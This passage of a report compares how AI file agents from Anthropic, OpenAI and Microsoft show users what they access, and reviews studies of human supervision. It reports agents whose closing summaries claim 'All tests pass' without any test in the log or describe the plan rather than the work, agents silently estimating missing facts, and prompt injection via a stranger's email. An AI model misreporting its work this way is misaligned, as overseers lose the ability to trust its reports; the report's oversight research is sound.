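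|---|---|---|---|
| Before: see a plan | Claude's approach (Nov 2026), with a wait for approval if the user enables it (Dec 2026) | No plan step described (Dec 2026) | Aim: review and approve the steps (Dec 2025) |
| Before: see which folders are in reach | The folders the user connected (Oct 2026) | The workspace, with no mention in settings of wider reading (Sept 2026) | Six known folders, as a group (Dec 2025) |
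| During: follow the steps | Progress indicators and reasoning (Nov 2026) | Progress, questions and approvals (Dec 2026) | Aim: monitor the plan (Dec 2025) |
| During: see files opened | Some activity, with advice to watch for unexpected files (Oct 2026) | Not described (Dec 2026) | Aim: every action observable (Dec 2025) |
| After: find a record | The session, and a page of past scheduled runs (Oct 2026) | The chat, and a page for scheduled tasks (Dec 2026) | Aim: a log that reveals tampering (Dec 2025) |
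| After: see a list of changed files | Not described (Oct 2026) | Not described (Dec 2026) | Not described (Dec 2025) |
| After: withdraw access | Control over connected folders, and pausing or deleting scheduled tasks (Oct 2026) | Settings for always-allowed apps and sites (by Dec 2026) | "Never allow" on each agent's page (Dec 2025) |

All three companies explain more clearly what an agent may access than what it did with that access. None of the guides describes a lasting list of the files an agent read. Anthropic gives businesses more detail by letting owners of Team and Enterprise plans stream Cowork events to their own monitoring software. Home users get the progress display and Claude's own summary.

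OpenAI's Codex app has a review pane where programmers can see changes to a project. But OpenAI's *Computer Use* warns that changes the agent makes by operating another app may not appear there until that app saves them and the project tracks them. On Windows in late 2025, one of the plainer signs of an agent at work was that the computer wouldn't go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation, which Microsoft listed as a known issue.

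### Why reading is easy to miss

People can usually tell that an agent has changed a file, because its date, name, location or text is different. A file that the agent has only read looks the same as before. Windows and macOS can store the time a program last opened a file, but they don't always update it, and it doesn't show which program opened the file.

Suppose a user asks for their 12 tax documents and the agent opens 60 files, including a letter from a clinic, to find them. The user gets the right documents in one folder. Nothing on the disk shows that the letter's contents went to the company's servers, where the model runs. Revoking the agent's access to the files afterwards only prevents further reading.

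Safeguards also focus on changes. Anthropic divides Claude's tools into those that read and those that write, and treats writing as inherently riskier. Claude Code's automatic check skips tools that only read or search, so the user is less likely to hear about an unwanted read than an unwanted edit.

People also pay more attention to what an agent changes than to what it reads. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, but only 26% watched which files the agent read.

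Of the 107 people, 105 were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 66 said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, so at least 64 held both views. These views are compatible only if the folder they open for reading contains nothing sensitive, and few people could be sure of that for a Documents folder they have used for ten years.

### What continues out of sight

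Claude's scheduled tasks run on Anthropic's servers even when the user's computer is off, but tasks that need local files depend on the desktop app. Anthropic acknowledges that users can't monitor these tasks in real time. It advises starting with low-risk jobs, avoiding sensitive files and reviewing the output of every run.

With a scheduled task, the request stays the same while the folder changes. Someone might ask Claude in January to tidy their Downloads folder every week. If they download test results from a clinic in June, Claude may open them that week because of a request the user has probably forgotten. The user won't be able to tell this from the output if the results end up in a sensible folder.

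OpenAI also lets users on most paid plans start a Work task automatically when something happens in a connected service, such as the arrival of a Gmail message. This lets other people influence when the agent runs, and a stranger's email could both start the task and contain a prompt injection. The user can open the task to see its trigger, condition and prompt. But as of 1 December 2026, the desktop app could only display the trigger, so users had to go to the web or a phone to change it.

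#### Answers that outlast the task

When a user chooses "Always allow" for an app in computer use, OpenAI's agent can use that app in later tasks without asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes two lasting permissions for connected services. "Allow low-risk actions" approves the current action and similar low-risk ones through the same account. "Always allow" covers future supported actions more broadly, but OpenAI doesn't offer it on accounts managed by an organisation. As with Claude's default modes, home users can have less protection than people with an IT department.

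Users often answer permission requests before they know how the agent behaves. In the user study for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, participants often shared more than they needed to. After the agent made mistakes, fewer of them let it share data automatically. A person who chose "Always allow" on the first day might choose differently a month later, but they don't get another prompt. OpenAI lets users remove such permissions on a settings page, but this helps only those who remember granting them. An app could instead let a permission expire after a few weeks without use.

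#### Memory shared between chat and files

In August 2026, Anthropic merged Claude's chat memory with its memory for Cowork tasks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, the shared memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max plans. On Team and Enterprise plans, it stays off until the individual user turns it on. Claude also began adding to the shared memory during a conversation instead of at the end.

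This saves people from explaining the same things twice. But someone who discusses a job search in chat, then asks Claude to prepare a report for their manager from a folder of work files, may not expect Claude to remember the job search. Claude doesn't store information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns that on, but The Next Web's list of these subjects doesn't include job searches.

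Claude's memory, at least, is easy to inspect. The settings show a list of topics that the user can read, correct or delete, and Claude displays a notice when it saves something on a sensitive subject. A similar list of the documents Claude has opened would make it much easier for the user to notice what Claude has read.

OpenAI's Computer History, which lets ChatGPT recall earlier work in the Mac apps and websites a user selects, is instead off by default. It doesn't take screenshots. IT Brief New Zealand reports that it stores temporary event files on the Mac for up to 48 hours. It makes plain-text memory files from them, which stay on the Mac until the user deletes them.

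#### Screenshots

Computer use depends on screenshots. Anthropic's *Computer use safety* explains that Claude takes them to understand how to navigate the screen. A screenshot of an email app can show twenty subject lines when the task concerns only one message. The user may have been thinking only of that message when they approved the app.

OpenAI applies a user's ChatGPT data controls to screenshots from computer use, but its guide doesn't give a retention period. Records of automatic checks might also contain screenshots, because OpenAI's reviewing agent sees some of what the original agent has read, which could include them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether these records keep screenshots, or for how long, so a user can't tell whether deleting a conversation removes every copy.

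### How well people supervise agents

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73% of the 115 practitioners claimed to understand their agents' behaviour fully, but 63% doubted some of the agents' accounts of their actions. Almost half of the 18 people interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent. The survey offered fixed answers, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable, but it seems easier to claim full understanding in a survey like this than in a half-hour interview.

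*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's confidence matched their performance. The study gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the checks provided but contained a hidden defect that broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

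A file assistant can make the same kind of mistake. If a user asks for their own tax documents and one of the 12 files in the new folder is their spouse's return, the folder still looks complete.

Knowledge of the subject helped participants find the defects, but experience with AI agents didn't. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. This is mildly encouraging for home users, who know their own files well, but less so for technical judgments, such as whether a script could overwrite something.

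Visible failures also made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task immediately before had failed obviously, but only one of 11 when a task that the agent had done correctly came between the obvious failure and the hidden defect. The numbers are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues point out that the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after they adjusted for that. Participants also did better in the second half of the session, after they had seen their earlier results.

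Following the agent live is hard even for people who try. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes attentive participants who lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped or was waiting for them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors and finds that human supervision improved the results, mostly because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions as the screen changed.

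Most of these studies recruited programmers or people who already used AI tools. Someone who has never heard of a shell command would probably find the technical parts harder, but might also be more suspicious.

### Whether plans, logs and summaries help

A plan seems to prevent some problems. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised web agents in four ways. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based methods, but those methods gave people less of an advantage in stopping such an action once it was visible. This supports showing users the list of file moves before the first one happens, when they can correct it without having to undo anything.

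Step-by-step records don't reliably help users notice an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

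The researchers then tried three shorter displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between displays, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

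In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the evidence. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 using the original display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. With only 12 participants these figures are imprecise, but they are a reason not to assume that a clearer display improves judgement, since it may mainly reassure people.

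Most users will see only the agent's closing summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such summaries with the logs of real coding sessions, using the 5,115 sessions out of 5,851 that had both. The average summary referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. When a model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the summary alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

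The 9.4% figure makes summaries look worse than they are. The method matches each statement to at most one action, so "I moved 340 files into six folders" would count as mentioning one move, even though it covers most of what happened. A summary that listed every action would also be as long as the log.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Some summaries contained the claim "All tests pass" when the log showed no test. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct. Relying on test results this way is dangerous if the developer takes them from the agent's summary.

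### Whether users should have to watch

Anthropic's safety guide supports both sides of a dispute about how much users need to know. It tells users they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should watch for unexpected patterns instead. But it also says, "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude," including the data Claude accesses and what scheduled tasks do. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* gives the university's users the same responsibility.

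Good evidence supports the view that people want a finished job and won't read a detailed display. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 42% of respondents sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. About 40% let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee said that following the reasoning too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Magentic-UI's users also found its full record tiring to read.

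But checking the outcome reveals only the mistakes that show up in it. Dissanayake's participants missed most of the hidden defects, and a user looking at a well-sorted folder can't tell that the agent also read a medical letter. People who say they care only about results may not have considered that they can't see all of them.

The opposing view is that nobody can be responsible for work they have no practical way of knowing about. According to a primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, people overseeing a system need to know its limits, observe what it does, control it and step in before a small mistake spreads. The primer also argues against leaving all of this to the individual user.

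I find this view more convincing on responsibility, but the studies don't support the usual remedy of showing users more. Extra detail made Magentic-UI tedious, and a better-organised display left people more confident in their mistakes. Anthropic advises users to watch for files they didn't mention, but a person who types "find my tax documents" hasn't mentioned any files, so they have nothing to compare the agent's choices with. Users also can't watch a scheduled task that runs while they're asleep.

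A short record after the task would suit both views better. For the tax documents, it could read "Opened 60 files in Downloads and Documents, moved 12, changed no contents", followed by any folder the user might not expect, such as one called Medical. The app should take these details from its own log, because the model's summary may describe what it planned rather than what it did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of 63 public documents and tools, adds that knowing an agent took an action doesn't show who authorised it. The record should also show whether the user approved each kind of action, an old "Always allow" covered it, or only an automatic check cleared it.

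Another model could help decide what belongs in the short version. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring systems can find, with evidence, important choices that an agent didn't report to the user. Such a monitor could flag that the agent had assumed "my" included a spouse's return. It could also miss things, so the full log should remain available.

Home users might not read even two lines. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that 58% of participants wanted lasting logs and 46% wanted to see what an agent had accessed, but the people who asked for logs may not open them any more often than they read the reasoning. A log is still useful when something goes wrong. The Mac user whose Documents folder emptied in September could at least confirm that the log contained no command to delete it.

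A log also creates a privacy problem, since its file names can reveal a diagnosis to anyone else who uses the computer. Storing the log only on the user's own disk and letting them delete entries, as OpenAI does with Computer History, would reduce that risk. However, a user who deletes an entry also loses the evidence of what the agent read.
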